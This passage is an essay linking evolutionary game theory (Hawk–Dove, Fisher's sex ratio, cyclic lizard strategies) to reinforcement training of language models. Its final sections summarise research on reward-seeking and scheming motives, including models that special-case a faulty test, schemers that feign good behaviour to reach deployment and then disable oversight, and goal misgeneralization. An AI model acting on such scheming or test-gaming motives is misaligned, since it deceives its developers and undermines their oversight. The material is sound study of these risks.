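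Under frequency-dependent selection, no trait is best in all circumstances. Okasha therefore begins his reply by counting a trait as an adaptation if it is a best response, meaning that it gives the individual the highest fitness available given what the rest of the population does. He considers this a natural extension of the ordinary idea of adaptation, because fitness always depends on the environment, and an individual's environment includes the other members of the population.

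Let w(y, x) be the fitness of an individual with strategy y when the rest of the population uses strategy x. A strategy x* is a best response to itself, or what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, if

w(y, x*) ≤ w(x*, x*) for every available strategy y

When a population has settled at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), each individual is doing as well as it can given what the others do, and rare alternative strategies can't invade. Okasha thinks we can then assign functions to the individual's traits.

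His first example is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith made famous. Animals meet in random pairs and compete for a resource worth V. Hawks fight, and Doves avoid fighting. A fight between two Hawks has a cost C greater than V. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

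If a share p of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a Dove's is (1 − p)V/2. These are equal when p = V/C.

Suppose V is 2 and C is 8. When 10% of the population are Hawks, a Hawk averages 1.5 and a Dove 0.9, so Hawks become more common. When half are Hawks, a Hawk averages −0.5 and a Dove 0.5, so Hawks become less common. At 25% both average 0.75, and no animal could do better by being the other type. They would do better if they were all Doves, averaging 1 each, but a single Hawk among them would average 2.

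### What the function of a trait leaves unexplained

Christie and colleagues apply this game to the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, which has two inherited forms. Red-headed birds produce more testosterone and drive black-headed birds away from nesting cavities. Black-headed birds use less energy fighting and raise larger broods. Wild populations have about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one.

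According to the selected effect theory, the function of the red-heads' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nesting cavities. Christie and colleagues don't dispute this, but they deny that this function explains why the trait exists. It doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have the trait, or why the trait didn't spread to all of them. To explain that, a biologist has to add that each form does better when it is rare and that the two do equally well at the present ratio. Even the survival of red-heads may depend on black-heads, because in some models a population of red-heads alone would collapse.

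Okasha concedes that the function is only part of the explanation, but he replies that this is true even in the simplest cases, where a full explanation would also include the genes involved and the alternatives that selection eliminated. In his view, the theory requires only that we can work out the function from a complete history, not the reverse. For example, if red-heads had driven out black-heads completely, high testosterone would have had the same function as it does now, despite the different history.

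Christie and colleagues also describe a population that starts entirely red-headed. Black-heads invade and increase until the population reaches the usual ratio, so selection only reduces the number of red-heads, and high testosterone seems to have no function. Okasha answers that selection can maintain a trait as well as spread it. If high testosterone stopped helping birds win nesting cavities, selection would quickly remove it.

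Other philosophers disagree about whether a partial explanation is enough. *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection* asks why one factor should count as a trait's function when several are needed to explain how common the trait is, and finds no satisfactory general answer. Kingsbury argues that Christie and colleagues misdescribe what the theory is meant to do.

Okasha's argument is stronger if the question is what high testosterone is for. But Christie and colleagues are right that knowing what it is for doesn't explain the proportions of the two forms, and Fisher's argument is about proportions. We can't conclude that half of all offspring should be sons just from knowing what a son contributes to his mother's fitness.

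### Populations that never settle

Okasha sees a more serious problem in populations that never reach a stable equilibrium. His example is a version of rock–paper–scissors in which a win is worth 2, a draw 1 and a loss 0. If everyone plays each action a third of the time, every strategy averages 1, so everyone is making a best response. But the population won't stay there. A mutant that always plays Rock also averages 1 and can become more common by chance. Paper then does better than Scissors, but as Paper spreads, Scissors gains the advantage, and then Rock does, so the population cycles.

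At most points in the cycle, few individuals are playing a best response. If half the population plays Rock and a quarter plays each of the others, the average payoff is 1.25 for Paper, 1 for Rock and 0.75 for Scissors, so three quarters of the population would do better by playing Paper. Selection operates throughout the cycle, but it doesn't produce well-adapted individuals.

The side-blotched lizard of California seems to be a real case. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that its males have one of three throat colours. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories. Blue males are less aggressive and defend smaller ones. Yellow males look like females and sneak into other males' territories to mate. Orange beats blue, blue beats yellow and yellow beats orange, and the frequencies of the three rise and fall in turn.

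Okasha thinks these strategies have no functions, because at any time most males are using one that selection is making rarer. Under the selected effect theory, however, each strategy has a function, because each has had periods when some effect made it successful. We could also require that a trait be useful now, but then functions would appear and disappear over the course of the cycle.

Okasha's argument relies heavily on an intuition that some readers will not share. It seems natural to say that a yellow male lizard's resemblance to a female is for getting past other males, whether yellow males are becoming more or less common. Each colour also persists because it does well when it is rare, much as red-headed finches do. His example is a more convincing case against saying that each lizard acts as if maximizing its fitness, because most of the lizards would do better with another strategy.

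A population can also fail to reach a stable equilibrium even when one exists. In some models, selection drives a population to the point where individual fitness is lowest. Mutants that differ from the majority can then spread, but their spread changes the conditions and the population returns to the same point. Okasha says nobody knows how often real populations fail to settle.

In 2014 Okasha and Paternotte doubted that the maximizing-agent analogy would extend to games, because populations don't always reach an ESS. Okasha's 2022 article is consistent with that doubt, though it readily describes individuals in games as well adapted. Grafen wanted a general link between selection and optimization, and a population that never settles is a counterexample to any such link in games. Okasha's 2022 claim is conditional on the population reaching a stable equilibrium, and he treats populations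 that don't as cases where the claim fails.

### Can a probability have a function?

In the simplest version of Hawk–Dove, each animal is a Hawk or a Dove for life. In another version, animals inherit a probability of playing Hawk, and the ESS is for every animal to play Hawk with probability V/C. If V is 2 and C is 8, each animal plays Hawk in about a quarter of its contests.

Okasha finds it more natural to assign a function to an action, such as playing Hawk, than to a strategy of playing Hawk with a probability of one quarter. Playing Hawk has the obvious effect of winning the whole resource when the opponent is a Dove. It is much harder to name an effect of playing Hawk with a probability of one quarter, because each contest involves an action, and that action earns the payoff.

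But this creates a difficulty, because animals inherit the probability and not the action. An animal that plays Hawk today might, by chance, have had ancestors who only ever played Dove. If a trait's function is something it did in an individual's ancestors, this animal's aggression has no function. Okasha solves this by looking at the whole ancestral population, where some animals did play Hawk and benefited from it. He thinks the theory needs this change anyway, to handle cases like water fleas of the genus *Daphnia*. Young fleas grow small teeth on their necks when they detect chemicals from predators. The teeth clearly function to protect a flea, even if none of its ancestors ever met the chemicals and grew any.

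We can more easily attribute a function to a rule for responding to circumstances than to a bare probability. Okasha describes a game in which one animal sees which of two situations has arisen and sends one of two signals. A second animal receives the signal and chooses an action, and both benefit if the action suits the situation. Once everyone uses the same code, the function of the sender's rule is to get the receiver to act appropriately in either situation, and an animal that followed a different rule would do worse.

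### Sons, even broods and even populations

Okasha's 2022 article doesn't mention the sex ratio, so what follows applies his argument rather than reporting his own reading of Fisher. In the simple models, the population settles at an even sex ratio, and every mother's brood is then a best response. His conditions for talking about function therefore seem to hold.

The function of producing a son is to give the mother descendants through the males of the next generation. If sons stopped fathering young, selection would quickly remove any inherited tendency to produce sons. Likewise, the function of producing a daughter is to give the mother descendants through the females.

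An even brood is more like playing Hawk with a certain probability. When the population's ratio is even, all broods are equally good, so every brood is a best response, including the even one. It is hard to name an effect of having five sons and five daughters that would make selection favour it over having ten sons or ten daughters.

We could look for such an effect in the past, but the answer would depend on the population's starting sex ratio. If most mothers once had 40% sons, a tendency to have even broods could have spread because it produced extra sons. If most once had 60%, it could have spread because it produced extra daughters. Under the selected effect theory, the same brood would therefore have opposite functions in two populations that are now identical. Sober valued Fisher's explanation because it doesn't depend on the starting ratio, so the explanation can't supply the history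 this function would need.

The even population ratio is nevertheless stable, and rock–paper–scissors helps to show why. In both cases, rare alternatives do exactly as well as the usual strategy at equilibrium, so stability depends on what happens if an alternative becomes more common. In Okasha's version of rock–paper–scissors, an individual that plays each action a third of the time averages 1 whatever the others do. The population as a whole also averages 1, so that individual never gains an advantage that would bring the population back to equilibrium. A mother with an even brood, however, does better than average whenever the population's ratio is not one half. Selection therefore reverses a change in the population's ratio, although it does not stop all-son and all-daughter mothers from increasing together in equal numbers.

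Wasps that share a patch are different, because a mother's mix of sons and daughters does affect her success. Suppose that two females each lay 20 eggs on a patch and that their offspring mate only with each other. In Hamilton's simplest model, a mother's success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons mate with. If each mother has five sons and 15 daughters, each scores 15 + 15 = 30. If one of them switches to ten sons and ten daughters, she has two thirds of the males on the patch but there are only 25 females, so she scores 10 + 16.7, or about 27. With two sons and 18 daughters, she also scores about 27. Having a quarter sons is therefore the best response in a stronger sense, because the alternatives are worse. A biologist can say that this mix gives the mother enough sons to compete for mates without using up eggs that could have been daughters. If she also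 changes the mix when more females arrive, there is a good case for saying that she has an as-if goal.

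## What in AI training corresponds to a population at equilibrium?

Fisher's argument depends on a population of parents who differ in the sex ratios of their offspring. A training run usually produces a single network, so it has no obvious counterpart to this population, but there are at least five candidates.

| Candidate | What has a share | What changes the shares | What equilibrium would mean |
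|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of one policy | Each possible output, whose share is its probability | Updates to the weights | The expected update is zero, and later updates undo small changes |
| Cognitive patterns in one network | Each pattern's influence on the output | Updates to the weights | On average, updates no longer strengthen or weaken any pattern |
| Agents trained against each other | Each strategy in use | Updates to each agent as its opponents change | No agent could gain by changing its strategy alone |
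| Runs from different random seeds | Each kind of finished model | Longer training, separately in each run | Longer training would not change the mix of models |
| Models competing for users | Each model's users | Users who switch and developers who imitate | Market shares stay constant and recover from small disturbances |

The equilibrium in the first row is a training equilibrium, a state in which the expected update is zero and further training undoes small changes.

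A cognitive pattern is a piece of a model's processing, such as a motive or habit, that training can strengthen or weaken. Patterns resemble genes more than organisms, because many of them act together in one individual. But their shares are hard to define, because their strengths don't have to add up to a fixed total, as the probabilities of a policy's outputs do. A habit of checking sums and a habit of flattering users can both grow stronger at once. Researchers also have no agreed way to count such habits.

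Runs from different seeds don't affect one another, so the success of one can't depend on how common its type is. When models compete for users, a model that is good at legal drafting gains fewer users from this skill once its rivals have it too. Competition for users is the candidate most like natural selection, since users choose among many separate models, but it doesn't describe what happens within a training run. The best-developed mathematics for training itself concerns the outputs of one policy and agents trained against each other.

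### Outputs as a population

Evolutionary game theory often describes selection with the replicator equation. If type i has share xᵢ and fitness fᵢ, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A type becomes more common while it does better than average. The same equation can also describe a policy, with xᵢ as the probability of output i and fᵢ as its reward. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the population–policy equivalence.

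The usual way to train a policy by reward is the policy gradient, which adjusts the weights in the direction that most increases the expected reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues compared it with the replicator equation in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). A network typically gives each output a score, which the softmax function converts into a probability. The score of output i changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄ under the replicator equation and at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) under the ordinary policy gradient. The extra xᵢ appears because an output the policy seldom produces has few chances to be reinforced.

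As a result, a rare output recovers slowly when it becomes the better choice. Hennes and colleagues showed this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. Their learner won if the choices matched, and its opponent won if they differed. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds, then switched to tails. By then the learner had almost stopped choosing tails, so the policy gradient was slow to bring tails back. When they added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while the shortfall of an algorithm equivalent to the replicator equation stayed nearly constant.

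Hennes and colleagues then removed the extra factor by changing one line of the algorithm. The result matches the replicator equation exactly only in the simplest case, with one situation and a separate score for each option. In a large network the scores depend on shared weights, so an update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, an effect the replicator equation doesn't include.

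### When the reward is fixed

Suppose answer A always earns a reward of 1, answer B always earns 0.5, and the policy starts by giving A 20% of the time. Under the replicator equation, the odds of A grow exponentially. At t = 10 the policy gives A 97% of the time, and B eventually disappears. *VSPO* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified model of GRPO, a widely used method for training language models. In that model, each worse answer becomes exponentially rarer relative to the best one.

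Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers from the model for each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This can look like frequency dependence. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In a group of eight, a correct answer scores 0.875 above the average if it is the only correct one, but only 0.125 above it if seven are correct.

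But in both groups a correct answer scores 1 more than a wrong one, so training favours correct answers however common they are. The replicator equation also subtracts the average, without changing which type is doing better. In Fisher's argument, by contrast, the advantage of sons becomes a disadvantage once they are too common. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, confirm that when an answer's reward depends only on that answer, subtracting the group average reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update.

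In the special case of two equally good answers, their ratio stays the same under the replicator equation, much as selection is neutral between all-son and all-daughter mothers at an even sex ratio. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the extra factor gives the more common answer an advantage, which is the opposite of Fisher's effect, where the rarer sex has the advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds this advantage for common answers in GRPO, where a correct answer too rare to appear in most groups tends to become rarer still.

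Training can also settle with the model still giving several answers even though the reward is fixed. Developers often penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with such a penalty has resting points where the model succeeds more often than the reference model did, though training is guaranteed to settle at one only if the penalty is strong enough. A policy that still gives several answers at the end of training is therefore not evidence of frequency dependence, because the penalty may be keeping it near the reference.

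### A training problem with Fisher's payoffs

Fisher's result requires the reward for an answer to fall as that answer becomes more common. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers at a time, divides 50 points equally among those that say A, and divides another 50 equally among those that say B. If 20 say A, each of them earns 2.5 points, while each of the 80 that say B earns 0.625. In general, if x is the share of answers that say A, each A answer earns 1/(2x) points and each B answer earns 1/(2(1 − x)). These are the values of a son and a daughter in the Shaw–Mohler formula.

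The average reward, like average relative fitness, is therefore 1 for every x, and the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1/(2x) − 1) = (1 − 2x)/2

The share of A rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. If the share starts at 0.2, its value at time t is x = 0.5 − 0.3e⁻ᵗ.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A, replicator equation | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
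| Reward for A | 2.50 | 1.28 | 1.09 |
| Reward for B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of A, ordinary policy gradient | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The ordinary policy gradient has the same equilibrium but approaches it more slowly, because its extra factor slows the spread of A while A is rare. With either method, a developer who watched only the average reward would see no change during training, even though the policy was changing a great deal.

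Group size also matters. If the developer samples two answers at a time and allots one point to A and one to B, two different answers earn 1 each and two identical answers earn 0.5 each. Both answers in a pair always earn the same, so their rewards are zero after GRPO subtracts the group average, and a policy that answers A 20% of the time doesn't change. With groups of four and two points each for A and B, a single A earns 2 while the three Bs earn 0.67 each, and training moves the policy toward answering A half the time.

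As with broods, an even split between answers A and B can come from a mixed strategy, in which a single policy chooses at random each time, or from a polymorphism, in which half the agents always answer A and the other half always answer B.

A language model can also divide its answers by prompt, for example by always saying A about history and B about chemistry. This policy is at equilibrium if the developer shares out the points across all prompts together, but it is not stable if the developer shares them out separately for each prompt, as with GRPO's groups. An occasional B about history would then collect all the points for B on that prompt, and training would make that answer more common.

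### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Developers already use rewards of this general kind, because training by reward tends to make a model repeat itself. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines an answer's quality with a measure of how much it differs from the others. Another method, GAPO, comes closer to Fisher's case. As *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes it, GAPO starts from a reward of 1 and subtracts the amount by which an answer's share of the group exceeds an equal share. With four valid answers, one that makes up half the group earns 0.75, and one that makes up a tenth earns 1.15.

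Gao and colleagues show that subtracting the group average is no longer harmless with such rewards. An answer that differs from the rest raises its own reward, but it also raises theirs, because they now differ from it. GRPO scores each answer relative to the group average, so the differing answer loses some of the credit for its difference, and possibly all of it.

They tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about nine billion weights. The model chose one of four options by replying with a letter, so they could read off its exact probabilities. The options had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and an answer's reward was its quality plus the share of the other answers in its group that differed from it. They compared GRPO with two other methods. REINFORCE scores answers against a baseline that doesn't depend on the group, and their own Team-GRPO credits each answer with its effect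 on the whole group's reward. The table gives the predicted resting points and the average reward that follows from the reward formula.

| Training method | Shares of the four options, best first | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| GRPO, groups of four | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0, 0 | 1.16 |
| REINFORCE | 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO | 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8%, 3.7% | 1.32 |

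REINFORCE comes closest to Fisher's equilibrium. At its resting point the best and second-best options both earn 1.25 and the third would earn only 1.2, so no single answer could earn more by switching to another option. Team-GRPO reaches the highest average reward, but its best option earns 1.46 and its second-best 1.21. If training credited each answer only with its own reward, the best option would spread and the average would fall. Likewise, individual advantage would not maintain the herd with few males, even though that arrangement is best for the group. Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to selection in a very small population, where an individual can gain by harming its neighbours as well as by doing well itself.

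After 500 training steps, all 12 runs with an exact prediction had settled very close to it. In each run, the differences between the predicted and actual probabilities of the four letters added up to at most 0.018. This is strong evidence that equilibrium reasoning can predict what a language model will do, at least when it chooses among four letters.

It also shows that the reward alone doesn't determine the equilibrium, since the same reward led to four different policies, and the difference can defeat the developer's purpose. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the spread of opinion in various countries on survey questions. With two answers per question, GRPO trained it to give the majority answer almost every time. The model's squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49 with GRPO but fell to 0.08 with Team-GRPO.

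### Agents that train against each other

In all these cases, the rewards depend on what one policy produces. When two policies train against each other, each policy's rewards depend on what the other has learned, and training may never converge.

Matching pennies is again the simplest example. Let p be the probability that the player who wins by matching chooses heads, and q the probability that the other player does. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the replicator equation for two players gives

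dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. Suppose p starts at 0.8 and q at 0.5. The second player shifts toward tails to avoid matching, and q has fallen to 0.2 by the time p reaches 0.5. The first player keeps shifting toward tails until p is 0.2, the second moves back toward heads, and both return to where they started. They can't settle at the equilibrium because the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays at 0.04, and at equilibrium it would be 0.0625. In the sex ratio case, the population settles because the corresponding product of the male and female shares rises to its maximum.

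Averaged over a full cycle, each player chooses heads half the time, so the average of play is at equilibrium although the current policies never are. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) that this happens with a large family of learning rules, including the replicator equation. Their result applies to zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if the equilibrium requires both players to use all their options. Almost every path the policies take keeps returning close to its starting point. With the ordinary policy gradient, even the average can fail to reach equilibrium, as Hennes and colleagues found in an uneven version of rock–paper–scissors.

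This matters because a developer releases one version of a model, usually the last, rather than the average of all versions from training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves only that the average converges for its language model method, and acknowledges this gap. Some methods make the current policy converge. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) keeps each player near a running average of its past policies and proves that the players reach an equilibrium if they start close enough to it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states that the standard learning methods it studies have no general guarantee in games with more than two players.

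The best-known attempt to handle cycles in practice is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. An agent trained only against its latest opponent can forget how to beat earlier ones. DeepMind therefore kept frozen copies of past agents in a league and trained its main agents against the whole league. It also trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in others. The closest thing to an equilibrium was a mix of agents in the league, so it would have been a mistake to infer from the mix how any one agent played.

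*SPIRAL* (2025) trains a single language model to play both sides of zero-sum language games. The two sides' rewards always add up to zero, so the model's average reward is zero whether it plays well or badly.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have one model propose programming problems and then try to solve them. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 if all of them succeed or all of them fail. With eight attempts, the proposer earns the most on average, about 0.65, from a problem that the solver has a 26% chance of solving. Once training has raised that chance to 90%, the proposer earns about 0.10 from the same problem.

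A type of problem therefore becomes less rewarding to propose as the solver gets better at it. This resembles the falling value of sons in Fisher's argument, but the cause is the solver's improvement. Until the solver stops improving, there is always a reason to propose something harder, so the balance also keeps moving.

*DARC* (2026) proves in a simple model that updating the solver can make the proposer's latest improvement counterproductive. It also reruns R-Zero, a method that trains the proposer and solver in turn, and finds that accuracy rose and fell across successive versions.

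Even agents with the same interests can fail to reach the best equilibrium. Huttegger and Zollman show this in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* with the kind of signalling game that Okasha discusses, in which a receiver must act on a sender's signal. If the sender always gives the same signal and the receiver ignores it, neither can gain by changing alone, although both would do better with a working code. With three or more situations, a population can also remain in a state where its signals distinguish some situations but not others. Huttegger and Zollman conclude that biologists need to study how a population changes as well as which states are stable. Agents trained together need to be studied in the same way.

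### One altered network instead of many organisms

The most important difference between selection and training is that selection sorts many organisms, while gradient training alters one network. When all-son mothers become more common, no mother with an even brood turns into one. In the A and B example, by contrast, the same network gives A 20% of the time at the start and 46% of the time later.

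Training may therefore explain an individual model's traits more directly than selection explains an individual organism's. It is more like Sam's reading lessons than the admission rule in Sober's classroom. If the developer had rewarded different answers, the same network would have ended up with different weights and would probably behave differently, so the dispute between Sober and Neander is less of an obstacle here.

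Training by reward still involves some sorting, because it reinforces only outputs that the model produces. A method the model never tries gets no reward, however good it is. What the model tries depends on its earlier training, usually on large amounts of text, so the reward can explain why one method became more common than another but not where either came from. The reward also affects the model's processing only through the outputs, so it may explain why a model gives an answer more often without showing how the model arrives at it.

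Developers also choose among trained models, which works like the admission rule. If a company trains ten models and releases the one with the best test scores, its choice explains why people are using a model with high scores, but not how that model came to have them.

### Training that stops early

Developers usually stop training before it reaches any equilibrium. They may run out of time or computing power, or find that further training raises the reward while making the model worse in other ways. Many then begin another stage with a different reward.

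Even in research designed to test equilibrium predictions, training may stop while the policy is still changing. Gao and colleagues trained their survey models for 200 steps. With Team-GRPO and eight answers per question, the error was still falling when training stopped, from 0.103 after 50 steps to 0.090 after 150 and 0.077 after 200. Across the 13 settings with exact predictions, the models gave their most common answer less often than they would at equilibrium, by about five percentage points on average.

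Before equilibrium, a model's behaviour depends on where it started. In the same way, the starting point of Sober's marble affects its position only until it settles at the bottom of the bowl. In the A and B example, a policy that starts at 20% A has reached 39% at t = 1, while one that starts at 70% has reached 57%, though both are heading for 50%. To explain why they differ, we need to know how often each gave A at the start and when the developer stopped training.

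## What does a training equilibrium predict about a single model?

Suppose developers train a coding model until its behavior stops changing, and it gives the best-rewarded output on every kind of task in its training. We then know what it does on those tasks. Its behavior on other tasks depends on which cognitive patterns produce its outputs, and quite different patterns could produce the same outputs on the training tasks.

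Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, narrow down the possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) by asking which cognitive patterns bring about their own selection.

### Patterns that bring about their own selection

Training rewards outputs, and a cognitive pattern gains or loses influence according to the outputs it produces. A pattern has a lot of influence if it substantially changes the probabilities of the model's outputs in many situations. Researchers could in principle measure this by comparing the probabilities with and without the pattern disabled. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow an example from Alex Turner, in which a circuit makes a network more likely to grab trash when trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns a high reward, training strengthens the circuit.

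Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern a motive for X if it favours whatever actions it predicts will lead to X. X might be long-term power, or a closing bracket after every opening one. They use the word to summarize a model's behaviour and don't claim that the network contains anything resembling a desire. Motives in this sense are therefore as-if goals, like the ones biologists attribute to wasps.

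To work out how strongly training favours a motive, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. In it, a coding model's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how well a second model grades the code. The test results and the grade determine the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have in deployment, when people use the finished model. Training favours a motive if pursuing it raises this influence.

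The motive that developers want may not score highest in training. Suppose one of 20 tests wrongly rejects correct code. A model that aims only to write correct code passes 19 tests, while one that adds a special case for the faulty test passes all 20. Training then favours adding the special case.

Motives also differ in how likely they are to arise in the first place, for instance because the text a model learned from makes some of them more familiar. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, which starts with prior odds and multiplies them by the strength of the evidence. If p₁ and p₂ are the initial chances of two motives, and w₁ and w₂ are how strongly training favours each, the comparison gives

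final odds = (p₁/p₂) × (w₁/w₂)

If both motives produce the same outputs in training, w₁ equals w₂ and the odds stay where they started. The replicator equation likewise keeps the ratio between two equally good answers constant. Nobody can yet measure these quantities in a real network, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows why more training of the same kind may not help separate the two motives.

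### Three kinds of motive behind the same code

Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motive that do as well as possible in their diagram:

- Fitness-seekers pursue their own influence in deployment, or something that leads to it directly. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which pursues reward.
- Schemers pursue something that influence in deployment would help them get. A schemer that wants long-term power performs well in training because this keeps its influence intact until deployment.
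- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the grader, that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour. Each may operate only in certain situations.

All three would add the special case for the faulty test, and their code could be identical. But their reasons would differ, which could lead to different behaviour later.

| | Why it satisfies the faulty test | What to expect in deployment |
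|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Passing the test raises the reward | Behaviour much as in training, unless it finds a way to control the reward itself |
| Schemer | A low reward could cost it its influence | Attempts to gain lasting power, such as disabling oversight |
| Kludge | Passing tests is one of its habits | Depends on the habits, and may be much the same as in training |

Developers who catch a model cheating on tests therefore can't tell from that alone how worried to be. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward whenever they became available, but a kludge that suits only the training tasks probably wouldn't pursue a strategy unlike anything in training.

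Developers also test models before releasing them, and this changes which motives survive. If they offer a reward-seeker a high reward for doing something harmful, it should accept, and they may then decide not to release it. A schemer has a reason to refuse, because it needs to reach deployment. Testing can therefore favour the motives developers intended, but also schemers that are good at passing tests.

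Even within one family, different motives can produce exactly the same behaviour in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares a motive for the total reward in an episode, which is one complete task, with a motive for the return on the current action. The return is the sum of the rewards from that action onward, with later rewards often counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

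Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose γ is 0.7 and a model can get 1 point now or 1.5 points two steps later. The return is 1 for the immediate point and 0.7² × 1.5, or about 0.74, for the delayed points. A return-seeker takes the point now, while a model that seeks the most reward per episode waits.

But developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, the return on every action then equals the reward for the whole episode, so both motives always lead to the same action. They could still lead to different behavior in deployment. Taking control from humans would require many actions toward one end, and a model concerned only with its present action might not sustain them. Redwood Research thinks this could make return-seekers somewhat safer, but does not rely on it.

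### Equal payoffs and identical behaviour

We can't infer an individual's goal from either Fisher's equilibrium or a training equilibrium, but for different reasons. At an even sex ratio, mothers who have only sons and mothers who have only daughters get equal payoffs, so the equilibrium allows both. When a model is trained on a fixed reward and there is one best output, any other output scores lower. Training then determines what the model does, but several motives could lead it to produce that output.

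This affects how much we can learn by watching. A biologist can find out whether a mother has only sons by counting her young, and needs to disturb the population only to find out why. An engineer could watch a coding model complete a million more training tasks without learning whether it is a reward-seeker or a kludge, because both would write the same code. To tell them apart, she has to find an input on which their outputs would differ. Such an input must exist, at least in principle, because Mallen and Shlegeris define a motive by the behaviour it predicts.

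The argument also assumes a single best output. Many different programs can pass the same tests, and training by reward alone doesn't favor one over another. A model can then produce any of them without losing reward, much as a mother can have sons or daughters without losing fitness when the sex ratio is even. The same is true if answers A and B each get less reward as they become more common, because both get the same reward at equilibrium. In such cases the equilibrium doesn't determine what the model does on a given prompt or why.

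If training rewards two motives equally, which one a network develops may depend on its random starting weights or the order of its training examples. Researchers can check for this by training the same network several times and changing only the random seed.

### The same score with different rules

Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen ran this check on a large scale in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020). They fine-tuned, or further trained, 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, on the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. All the copies learned from the same examples and differed only in random details of the training.

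On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

A model can do well on the training examples by checking whether the two sentences share words, or by working out who did what to whom. The two rules usually give the same answer on these examples, so training put little pressure on the copies to learn one rather than the other. The researchers could predict from a score of 84% on the ordinary test that a copy would score about 84% on similar sentences, but they could infer almost nothing about which rule it had learned.

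*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, describes a case that looks more like a difference in goals. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

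In training, a motive to get the coin and a motive to run to the right would have led to the same moves, so training did not separate them. Anyone watching the agents then could reasonably have said that they were trying to get the coin. The agents made the mistake much less often when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, because running to the right then sometimes earned no reward.

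### Which motive should we expect?

Researchers disagree about which motive a model is likely to learn when several would earn the same reward. Some expect powerful models to seek reward because developers train them on many kinds of task, and a model will sometimes meet a new kind for which it has no suitable habit. A motive to find out what earns reward would do better there than old habits, so training would strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing every text. However, if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits may be enough.

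A schemer's motive could be just as general as a reward-seeker's, and there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward. But a schemer has to work out each time why earning reward serves its long-term goal, which takes extra processing. If that reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may disappear, leaving a reward-seeker. Nobody knows whether these considerations favor schemers or reward-seekers overall in a large network.

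In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued against expecting a trained network to seek reward. In his view, the training algorithm uses reward to alter the network, and the network need not represent reward at all. A circuit for grabbing trash grows stronger because grabbing trash earned a reward, even if nothing in the network predicts rewards. Similarly, a gene for producing extra sons can spread because it brings more grandoffspring, even if no mother keeps track of how many she has.

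On this view, the order of events in training matters a great deal. A model penalized early in training for a crude form of cheating might never try anything similar again, and so miss a subtler form that would have earned a higher reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find such histories somewhat plausible and acknowledge that their method would not help much to predict the result.

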